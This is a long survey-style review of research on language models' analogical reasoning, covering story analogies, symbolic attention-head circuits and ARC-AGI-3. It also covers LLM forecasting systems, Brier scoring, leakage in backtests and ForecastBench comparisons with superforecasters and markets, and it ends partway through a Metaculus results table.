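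Lewis and Mitchell tested story analogies with the same 18 problems as the 2023 study. In one, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten, wants to check, can't reach them and is disappointed. In the matching story, a girl suspects that some records are bad, wants to buy them to find out, can't afford them and is disappointed. In the wrong story, she wants the records, can't afford them and then decides that they are probably boring. The two stories about the girl have nearly the same characters and events but different causes.

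GPT-4 picked the right story 18 out of 18 times when it came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. If order made no difference, all five of GPT-4's errors would occur with the same ordering less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 also did better in the 2023 study's data when the right story came first, scoring 16 out of 18 versus 11, so the bias is probably real.

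Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often matched the first one sentence by sentence, which a solver could use as a shortcut. When they reworded the correct stories to remove this similarity, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that 18 stories are too few to show that the rewording affected GPT-4 more than people.

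The experiments on both sides used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which mostly answered immediately, without writing out their reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately excluded written reasoning and models trained to reason, because the original claim was about solving problems without such help. Their results show that the tested models' skill at analogy was real but fragile, and provide little evidence about later models.

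### Heads that keep track of roles

Test scores can't show whether a model represents an abstract relation or matches its input to similar text. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside the model instead. Taylor Webb, the first author of the 2023 study, is also an author of this one. Their main task has two possible rules. Under the rule ABA, the third item repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. A prompt gives two complete examples and an incomplete one:

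- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, ?

The answer is "ks". The items are random tokens, so associations between particular words can't help. Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of these problems right.

Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads solve the task in turn:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, compare the items within each example. At the second "iac", they attend to the first one and record that this item has the same role as the item in first place. They record the role, A, and largely leave out which token fills it.
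2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They look back at the last item of each complete example, find A both times and predict that A comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in the later layers, look up which token has role A in the current example and produce "ks".

The second step resembles what induction heads do when they continue a repeated piece of text, except that it continues a pattern of roles. The two behaviors seem to come from separate components, since their scores had a correlation of only 0.13 across all heads.

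To test this account, Yang and colleagues used activation patching, copying the output of some heads from one prompt into another that has the same answer but a different rule. For example, the first prompt might give "cat dog cat" as a complete example, followed by "sun ink". The rule is ABA, so the answer is "sun". The second might give "dog cat cat", followed by "ink sun". The rule is ABB, so the answer is again "sun". If the heads copied from the second prompt into the first carry the token "sun", the answer will stay the same. If they carry the role "same as the second item", the model should apply it to "sun ink" and answer "ink", which is wrong for both prompts.

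They measured the effect by how far the model's preference moved:

$$s = \bigl(f^*(\text{ink}) - f^*(\text{sun})\bigr) - \bigl(f(\text{ink}) - f(\text{sun})\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the model's raw score for a word before patching and $f^*$ its score afterwards. If "sun" leads by 8 to 5 before and "ink" leads by 7 to 6 afterwards, $s$ is $1 - (-3) = 4$.

Patching moved the answer toward "ink" in two places: the early layers at the last item of each example, and the middle layers at the end of the prompt. These are where the first two groups of heads should be. For the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same rule but with the last two words swapped. Patching in later layers then changed the literal word. Relatively few heads had any of these effects.

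In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues also switched the heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three groups. When they switched off other heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same drop. This was a somewhat easier test than a comparison with random heads, because they chose the control heads for having the smallest effects on this task.

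The roles aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads depend mainly on an item's role but also slightly on the particular token. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates the three-step procedure, and suggest that this may be why models reason better about some kinds of content than others. If so, the mechanism would be consistent with both sides of the dispute over letter strings, since a model could have a general procedure that works less well on unfamiliar material.

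The final version of the paper extends the evidence to letter strings and word analogies, and covers 13 models. It found the three groups of heads in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, but the results were less clear for GPT-2, the oldest of the four. GPT-2 differs from the others in training data and design as well as scale, so this result alone doesn't show that the mechanism appears only above a certain scale.

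### Examples that strengthen an existing mechanism

A follow-up paper, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026), found the same three stages in smaller models, including Gemma 2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. On ABA problems, this model was right 17% of the time after one example and 99% after ten. It used mostly the same heads from the first example onward, and the effect of some grew as much as eightfold as examples were added.

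Wessel then copied the activations of these heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one. Accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. Part of that gain may come from copying the answer itself, because the two prompts shared their final example and copying the retrieval heads' activations alone raised accuracy to 67%. In a stricter test, Wessel copied the activations of the symbolic induction heads from prompts with entirely different words. Llama 3.1-8B reached 83% accuracy whether the words were the same or different. In Gemma, different words produced about two thirds of the improvement that the same words did, and in Qwen 3-4B about half. The rule in these heads is therefore nearly independent of the words in Llama and partly independent of them in the other two models.

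The procedure even worked on prompts with no examples, such as "sun ink" alone. Gemma almost never follows the ABA rule on such a prompt, as expected, since the prompt doesn't indicate a rule. When Wessel patched 16 of the model's 208 heads, Gemma followed ABA 56% of the time with activations copied from ABA prompts, and ABB 73% of the time with activations copied from ABB prompts. Patching random heads had almost no effect.

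Adding a single fixed vector for the rule, averaged from prompts with ten examples, did even better, raising ABA to 86%. With the retrieval heads switched off, the figure fell to 13%. This fits the proposed order of the stages, because the vector supplies the rule but the retrieval heads are still needed to turn it into a word.

The model already had a working internal mechanism for the task when its score was poor, which matters for the study of emergent abilities. A low score after one example means that the signal is weak, and more examples strengthen it. This result is about the number of examples, so it doesn't show that larger models improve in the same way.

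Few abilities have causal evidence this detailed, but the task is very simple. Completing ABA requires recognizing and copying a repeated item, whereas "abc → abd" also requires knowing which letter comes next. Wessel saw the same growth in signal on simple letter strings but didn't report patching experiments on them. Neither study examined stories or the closed GPT models that the dispute was about.

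### Scores in late 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet test to five newer models in November 2026. Each model answered 600 problems with a one-letter step and 600 with a two-letter step.

| Model | One-letter step | Two-letter step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99% | 97% |
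| Kimi K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

Four of the five models beat the people in the earlier study, who averaged 51.5% with the two-letter step. GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's newest model by then. Long and colleagues don't describe giving the models a code tool, and GPT-5.4 scored 89% on the one-letter problems even at low reasoning effort. The best models no longer have the problem that kept GPT-4 at 22% on this test, whether that was counting or something else.

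The low scores may understate what the weaker models can do. With the two-letter step, Qwen3.8 got 3% of the sequence-repair problems right and Kimi K3 got 48%. Excluding that problem type, Qwen3.8 would average about 75% and Kimi K3 about 93%. GPT-4 with code had also failed completely on the sequence-repair problems, and with the two-letter step all its wrong answers had followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues scored by exact match and didn't check whether wrong answers followed such rules.

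The high scores all come from problems that use one shuffled alphabet, and the test and its problems had been public for well over a year. Hodel and West invented the alphabet so that models couldn't have seen it, but a model from 2026 could have. GPT-5.4 may well score as high on a new alphabet, as GPT-4 with code did, but Long and colleagues didn't try one. They also didn't repeat the tests with moved gaps or reordered stories, where counting was never the problem.

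Abstract grid puzzles are a related test with newer material. In the original ARC-AGI puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. By early 2026, models had nearly mastered the second edition. The third, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March and replaced the fixed grids with small games that have no instructions, so the solver must also discover the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring. By late July, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had reached 100% on the public games with a system built around a general model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on non-public games when it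 could carry forward only its own notes. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, even at a lower reasoning effort. The spring scores alone gave forecasters little reason to expect this jump, but scale alone can't explain it, because so much depended on what the model could remember from one move to the next.

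## Forecasting: how a model turns news into a probability

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of an event by weighing whatever evidence is available. Statistical forecasting instead extends a series of numbers, such as monthly sales, and works best when data are plentiful and conditions stay much the same. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample question from April 2023, which asked whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1. It did, on April 20. Before the launch, SpaceX had a launch license, a frozen valve had stopped the first attempt, and Elon Musk had said the company would try again in a few days. With no series to extend, a forecaster had to judge how serious the valve problem was and how far to trust Musk's schedule.

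The two kinds of forecasting can overlap. *ForecastBench* gives half its weight to questions generated from data series, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10% over a given period, and half to questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which are more often about one-off events.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and only the first happens, the score is (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01)/3 = 0.137. A forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

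The score rewards honesty. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a short proof. If an event has a true probability $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$p^2(1-q) + (1-p)^2 q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. For an event with a true probability of 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, saying 90% gives 0.25, and saying 100% gives 0.30. The term $q(1-q)$ remains even for a perfect forecaster, so the best achievable score depends on how uncertain the events are.

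Scores on different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test with 50 toss-up questions and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who perfectly predicts which rare events happen but gives every toss-up a 50% chance scores 0.125. Another who gives every rare event a 5% chance but lowers the toss-up score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 overall, and so looks better because lower scores are better.

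Many studies also report calibration, which measures whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration alone can mislead, as Paleka and colleagues show with the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but useless. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecast is less well calibrated, because one in five (20%) of the favorites won, but it is more informative. It rightly gets the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

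### From one model to a crowd of models

*Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (Schoenegger and Park, 2023) tested GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the median human forecast (lower is better). GPT-4's score was not significantly different from the 0.25 it would have earned by always forecasting 50%. But with so few questions and scores that varied widely between them, the standard error was about 0.04, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage of 0.05.

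A few months later, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked twelve models for forecasts on 31 questions from another Metaculus tournament and took the median. The median beat a constant forecast of 50% and was statistically indistinguishable from the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people, but with only 31 questions, this doesn't show that the two were equally good. The models also leaned toward yes, with an average forecast well above 50%, although about half the events didn't happen.

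Averaging helps because forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose one model gives an event 90%, another gives it 50%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, and the gain is larger when the forecasters disagree more. But if all the models share a bias toward yes, averaging does not remove it.

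### The parts of a forecasting system

Halawi and colleagues built a system around GPT-4 that first looks for news. It works in six steps:

1. A model writes search queries, partly by breaking the question into sub-questions. For an election, these might cover campaign finances and the economy as well as the polls.
2. News services return articles published up to the simulated date of the forecast.
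3. GPT-3.5 rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops the low-rated ones.
4. GPT-3.5 summarizes the remaining articles, and the system passes on the 15 most relevant summaries.
5. GPT-4 restates the question, argues for both outcomes, weighs the arguments and makes a first estimate. It then considers whether it is over- or underconfident and how often such events usually happen.
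6. The system combines six forecasts, using an average that limits the influence of outliers. Three come from GPT-4 with different prompts, and three from a version of GPT-4 with further training.

For that further training, models wrote 73,632 forecasts, with reasoning, on older questions. Halawi and colleagues kept only forecasts that beat the human crowd's and were within 15 percentage points of it. They set that limit because a wild guess that happens to come true scores very well, and training on such guesses would teach overconfidence. The filtering left 13,253 forecasts, and they used the 6,000 most recent.

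On 914 test questions, the full system scored 0.179 and the human crowd 0.149. The system's score worsened to 0.186 without the specially trained model, and to 0.206 without that model or the news search. The best model with a simple prompt scored 0.208, so most of the improvement came from search and very little from the elaborate prompt. The system also tended to hedge, rarely giving very low probabilities even when the crowd was nearly certain. Halawi and colleagues suspect GPT-4's safety training was the cause.

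The basic design was still in use in 2026. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe a system from the company Cassi that also generates sub-questions, searches, and filters the results for relevance and recency. In that version, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 then made forecasts, and another model analyzed their reasoning to produce a final one. If a question came from a prediction market and the forecast differed a lot from the market price, a model reviewed the forecast and could change it. This last step improved the score by almost 0.01. Using the market price makes the forecasts more useful, but weaker evidence of what the models can work out themselves. Cassi's system led the ForecastBench leaderboard in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the system's overall design was still similar by then, with refinements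 to how it gathers and organizes information.

A much simpler system from xAI did about as well as Cassi's in the earlier results. The system gave a preview version of Grok 4.20 the question, search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. Apparently, a strong model can do much of the work that Halawi and colleagues had to build a system around GPT-4 to do.

Good engineering around a model still improves its forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, compares the top five systems in a late-2025 tournament with the same models used without that engineering. The systems scored 5 to 11 points more per question. The best models gain about 0.9 points a month on the same scale, so the engineering helped about as much as six to twelve months of progress in the models. The most successful builders also used more sources and more model calls,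 though this may partly reflect how careful they were in general.

Some systems adjust the final number statistically. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which a supervising model reconciles several forecasts before a calibration step. A common method, Platt scaling, changes a forecast $p$ to $p'$ with the formula

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b,$$

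where $a$ and $b$ come from past forecasts. If a system has been too cautious and $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%. In Metaculus's analysis, this kind of adjustment improved scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Cassi doesn't use it, having found that current models are already fairly well calibrated.

### Training a model to forecast

Several teams have used reinforcement learning to train models specifically for forecasting. The model writes several forecasts for one question, a program scores them, and training makes the reasoning behind the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developers must choose whether to score the forecasts against the actual outcome or the price on a prediction market.

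Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, uses a die to show the problem with rewarding forecasts based on single outcomes. The right probability of rolling a six is 1/6, but whenever a six comes up, a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward. Such errors average out over many questions, but they add a lot of noise. To test how much this noise matters, Levy used math problems with answers between 25 and 75 and replaced each answer with either 100 or 0, treating the original answer as the percentage chance of getting 100. The results were closer to those of a model trained on the exact answers in one run, but closer to those of a model rewarded only for using the right format in another.

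A market price is a less noisy training target because it is already a probability. Levy trained small models on the prices of 512 heavily traded questions on the prediction market Polymarket. One of them, with 1.5 billion parameters, came closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This shows that the small model learned to imitate the market, including its mistakes. It also received summaries written by a model with web access, and those summaries could have mentioned the odds.

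Training on outcomes has worked better for other teams than Levy's experiments would suggest. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an ensemble trained this way was more accurate and better calibrated than leading reasoning models on 1,265 Polymarket questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this training to improve the Brier score of Qwen3-32B by 27% and halve its calibration error. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

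These models learned to forecast from information that someone else had collected. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search during training, so the reward also shaped how it gathered evidence. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, while its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. On past questions it beat four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which already had successors.

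*AlphaBet* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Bereket and Leskovec that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, can make models overconfident. GRPO compares the forecasts for each question and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread of those rewards.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 80% and the model writes two forecasts, 75% and 85%. If the event happens, 85% scores better by 0.04. If it doesn't, 75% scores better by 0.16. The event is four times as likely to happen as not, but the score difference is four times as large when it doesn't, so the two effects balance and the model stays near 80%. Dividing the score differences by the spread of the scores makes them the same size. Training then raises the forecast four times out of five and lowers it once, by the same amount each time, so the model drifts toward 100%.

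### How past questions give away their answers

Researchers would have to wait months or years to score forecasts of future events, so they often use backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. The model is supposed to use only information from before a chosen date, but later information can get in through its training text, its search results, or the choice of questions.

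The most obvious way for a model to have learned an outcome is from its training text. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, point out that a model asked today who will win the 2022 World Cup answers Argentina because it has read the reports. Testing only on events after a model's stated cutoff date helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the training text excludes them. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They note that it could have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

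Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't work well either. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably tell which parts of their knowledge are too recent. The paper proposes breaking the model's reasoning into separate claims and allowing only those that a program has verified as old enough. This should remove explicit references to later events, though a model that knows the answer might still choose old facts that support it.

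Search engines leak later information because their date filters are unreliable. Pages change without getting a new date, and old articles can appear beside new headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Nobel Peace Prize winner Nihon Hidankyo in articles from before October 2024. One result carried a January date but mentioned the prize, which was announced in October. The ranking of results can also leak information. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Removing articles that mention the outcome wouldn't fix the ranking, because each article may have been written before it.

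The choice of questions can reveal an answer even to a model with no information about later events. Halawi and colleagues used questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could resolve early only if a war had begun, so its inclusion meant the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset could be answered this way, and at least 10% in another. Questions written afterwards from news reports can be worse. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

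Even the simulated date of a forecast can hint at the answer. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline resolves early only if it happens. If researchers set the simulated dates at fixed fractions of the time until a question resolved, early dates would suggest that the answer was yes. Halawi and colleagues avoided this by calculating the dates from the official closing date.

Training on past questions can also give away the answers to others, because a model trained on who won an election can infer who won the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model has then always been trained on what happened just before each event, so it is trained only on short-range forecasts.

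### Live tests and replayed markets

A live test uses questions that nobody can answer yet. When ForecastBench began, it released 1,000 questions every two weeks and gave teams 24 hours to submit forecasts. Metaculus scored 173 systems on 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament. Foresight Arena has each system submit a coded fingerprint of its forecasts before the deadline and reveal the forecasts afterwards, so nobody can copy a rival's forecast or change their own after the deadline.

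Live tests are slow, and small differences take many questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 over market prices. An advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. Live tests also don't stop a system from looking up what people or markets think. ForecastBench scores forecasts on a market question against the latest crowd forecast until the question resolves, so a system that copies the crowd will score well until then.

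HINDCAST tries to make backtests safer by replaying old Polymarket questions with a fixed archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments. The database uses their exact time stamps to return only those written before the simulated date. Ye and colleagues tested nine open models, all older than the questions. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, with Qwen3-32B's falling from 0.234 to 0.179. Access helped when Reddit users had discussed relevant evidence in advance, but made forecasts worse when they had only speculated.

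This is good evidence that search can help without leaking the answer, but it probably exaggerates the benefit. Ye and colleagues chose the 216 questions partly by how strongly the archive supported the outcome, which they already knew. The simulated date was also usually the day before the market closed, when the evidence is strongest.

In ForecastBench's first results, by contrast, access to news did not improve the top scores. The models already had the crowd's forecasts on market questions, and those forecasts would reflect news the crowd had read, so a search could add less.

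### Whether accuracy jumps with scale

The most direct evidence on scale is still the 2024 ForecastBench results, in which scores improved roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. Judging by the reported correlation and p-value, the trend rests on only about nine models. If it continued, models would match superforecasters at 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, but the 95% interval ran from 9.7 × 10²⁵ to 8.7 × 10²⁸, a range of almost 900-fold. Scores also improved with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences between answers. For every 100 points of Arena rating, a model's Brier score, where lower is better, was about 0.03 lower.

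Progress over time also looks gradual, though models that copy market prices can distort the trend. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. A model that copies prices can score little better than the prices themselves. When the prompts left out the prices, scores on market questions improved by 0.036 a year, more than twice as fast as when the prompts included them.

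Newer models don't always forecast better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions with no news or background. On the later half of the questions, Qwen2.5's score improved from 0.234 with 7 billion parameters to 0.210 with 32 billion (lower is better). Always giving the overall share of yes outcomes would have scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and neither newer versions nor the more expensive tier did significantly better, even though three of the four had training cutoffs after some of the events, which may have given the newest models an advantage. A better model may have little to reason about without recent news, so this result doesn't conflict with the gains of systems that search.

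Halawi and colleagues' tests of models without search come closest to showing an emergent jump. They describe most of the 14 models as close to or worse than the Brier score of 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%, and only the GPT-4 and Claude 2 families as clearly better. But the models differed in much more than size, and a model that scores 0.25 may still predict better than chance. For example, a model that picks the right side 70% of the time but always assigns its pick a 90% probability scores 0.25. If it assigned 70% instead, it would score 0.21. A family of models could therefore pick the right side more and more often while its Brier score stayed flat, then appear to improve suddenly once its probabilities matched its accuracy more closely.

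## Forecasting: comparison with the best people and with markets

Always answering 50% is an easy standard to beat, so researchers also compare models with superforecasters and with prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Ideally, everyone would answer the same questions at the same time with the same information. The best-known comparison is far from this ideal because the people answered their questions two years before the models did.

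### How ForecastBench scores people and models

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which it describes as the only benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. The pseudonymous author Dominus (2026) worked out the details of its scoring from its public code and data in *The Copier Line*. Each round has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, which are generated from data series. Forecasters see each market question with the platform's price or crowd forecast from ten days before their answers are due.

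Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round, on July 21, 2024, and the benchmark uses their median forecast. By August 2026, outcomes were known for 521 of their dataset questions and 57 of their 90 market questions. The overall score gives the two types equal weight, so each resolved market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question.

The models have since answered other questions, so the benchmark has to adjust scores for difficulty. For a market question, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If a forecaster said 80%, the market said 70% and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how well models did on them.

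Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted these scores into an index on which higher is better:

$$\text{index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{a+C}\right).$$

For market questions, $a$ is a forecaster's average adjusted score, and $C$ is the market price's average squared error over all the questions, which was 0.0769 on August 11. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always said 50% would score about 50.

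Index scores from different dates aren't comparable, because $C$ changes as more questions resolve. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score (−0.0173) stayed the same. The later questions were harder for the market, which raised $C$ by 37%.

### The parity finding

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the leading systems were less accurate overall than the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Google DeepMind's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would fall at least this far behind about 14% of the time. None of the p-values is below the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the institute called the systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

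Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas dataset questions favor a program that can look up a lot of data and work out base rates. Models had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries ranked above them by July on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions.

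The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, that the statistical link between those predictions and newer questions becomes less reliable with time, and that the results fit parity better than a lead for AI. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives overall index scores from the autumn: 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. He points out that someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't. Superforecasters are therefore far from perfect, and a system could in principle beat them by a wide margin.

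### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the finding later that month in *Not So Fast*. It argued that the institute had compared improving machines with a one-time sample of people who had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and the company cited randomized trials in which teams beat individuals.

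The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the first point among its own caveats. The second point suggests that the 2024 score underestimates what superforecasters can do at their best, though a median of 39 people already has much of the advantage of a crowd. A reader of the 2025 ForecastBench update by Bastani and colleagues complained instead that the comparison was unfair to the model, because a single model had to compete with a whole group. That complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

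Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgment about novel events. Two of the institute's own example questions were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases contain much of what a forecaster needs to answer them.

The comparison also favors AI systems because they get many attempts, while the human score comes from one group and one attempt. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from early 2026, quotes a survey respondent who expected some system to pass the human score by chance, given enough evaluations. If twenty systems were all slightly worse than the superforecasters, the luckiest could easily rank above them.

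The objection that AI systems copy market prices is harder to settle with the published scores. GPT-4.5's forecasts had stayed very close to the market prices in its prompt, and Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the top systems were doing the same. Good Judgment cited a Financial Times backtest of forecasts about the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market, and in explaining one forecast it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

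According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Fed's rate decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's figure was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90% for a time. The Fed cut rates, so a forecast of 100% gets a Brier score of 0, one of 92% gets 0.006 and one of 88% gets 0.014. But a single decision can't show who had the better judgment, because if the true chance of a cut was 92%, people who said 100% would still look better than the market 92% of the time.

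### What the market price contributes

Forecasters see a market price ten days older than the one the benchmark uses to measure difficulty, and the older price is slightly less accurate. On 3,175 questions where both prices were available, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767 (lower is better). Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the older price unchanged would score 70.93 on the index.

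| Forecast on market questions, August 2026 | Index |
| --- | --- |
| The institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price shown, unchanged | 70.93 |
| The newer price, unchanged | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute's own models did barely better than someone who always said 50% when they weren't given the market price. They did much better when they were given it, but copying the price would have been better still. These models lack the tools of the leading systems, so the result doesn't show how Cassi's system would do without the price. Nobody has tested the outside systems on the same questions with and without the price.

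Dominus also compared 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, about 2.5% of forecasters who exactly match the market would appear to beat it on a 95% interval.

The test that produced the 442 used adjusted scores, so it compared entries with the newer price. Dominus describes the 442, not quite accurately, as entries that did worse than the price they were shown. A forecaster could beat the price in the prompt and still lose to the newer one, which reflected ten more days of news. Dominus separately reports that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than someone who copied the older price. The other 69 scored higher, some of them probably by luck.

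Before the correction, the two entries that beat even the newer price were Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the reference group from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it led the same leaderboard, with much of the same data.

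One anonymous entry among the top 30 may have copied market prices, since its forecasts were within half a percentage point of them on 67% of questions. This may be weaker evidence than it sounds, because about half the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where most sensible forecasters would be close to it. An outside system may also have looked up a newer price itself.

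Like the AI systems, the superforecasters saw market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The comparison is therefore fairer on this point than Good Judgment implies, but it is narrower than it looks because it mainly tests how much forecasters can improve on the price. Repeating the price shown scores about 21 points more than always answering 50%, and the superforecasters added fewer than five points to that.

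A forecaster that is less accurate than the market may still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. Flahavan reports in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the consensus on heavily traded markets, but that combining its forecast with the price was more accurate than using the price alone. For someone who can already look up the price, testing whether a forecast improves on it in combination is probably more useful than testing whether the forecast beats it alone. ForecastBench could run this test on the forecasts it already has.

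### Live contests against professionals

Metaculus runs contests in which bots and people forecast the same questions at about the same time. In the spring 2026 contest, as Metaculus describes it, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions and combined their forecasts into a team forecast, so luck on the shared questions did not affect which bots made the team.

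The score for each question is $100\ln(b/p)$, where $b$ and $p$ are the probabilities the bot team and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave the outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 70%, the score is −15. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
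| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
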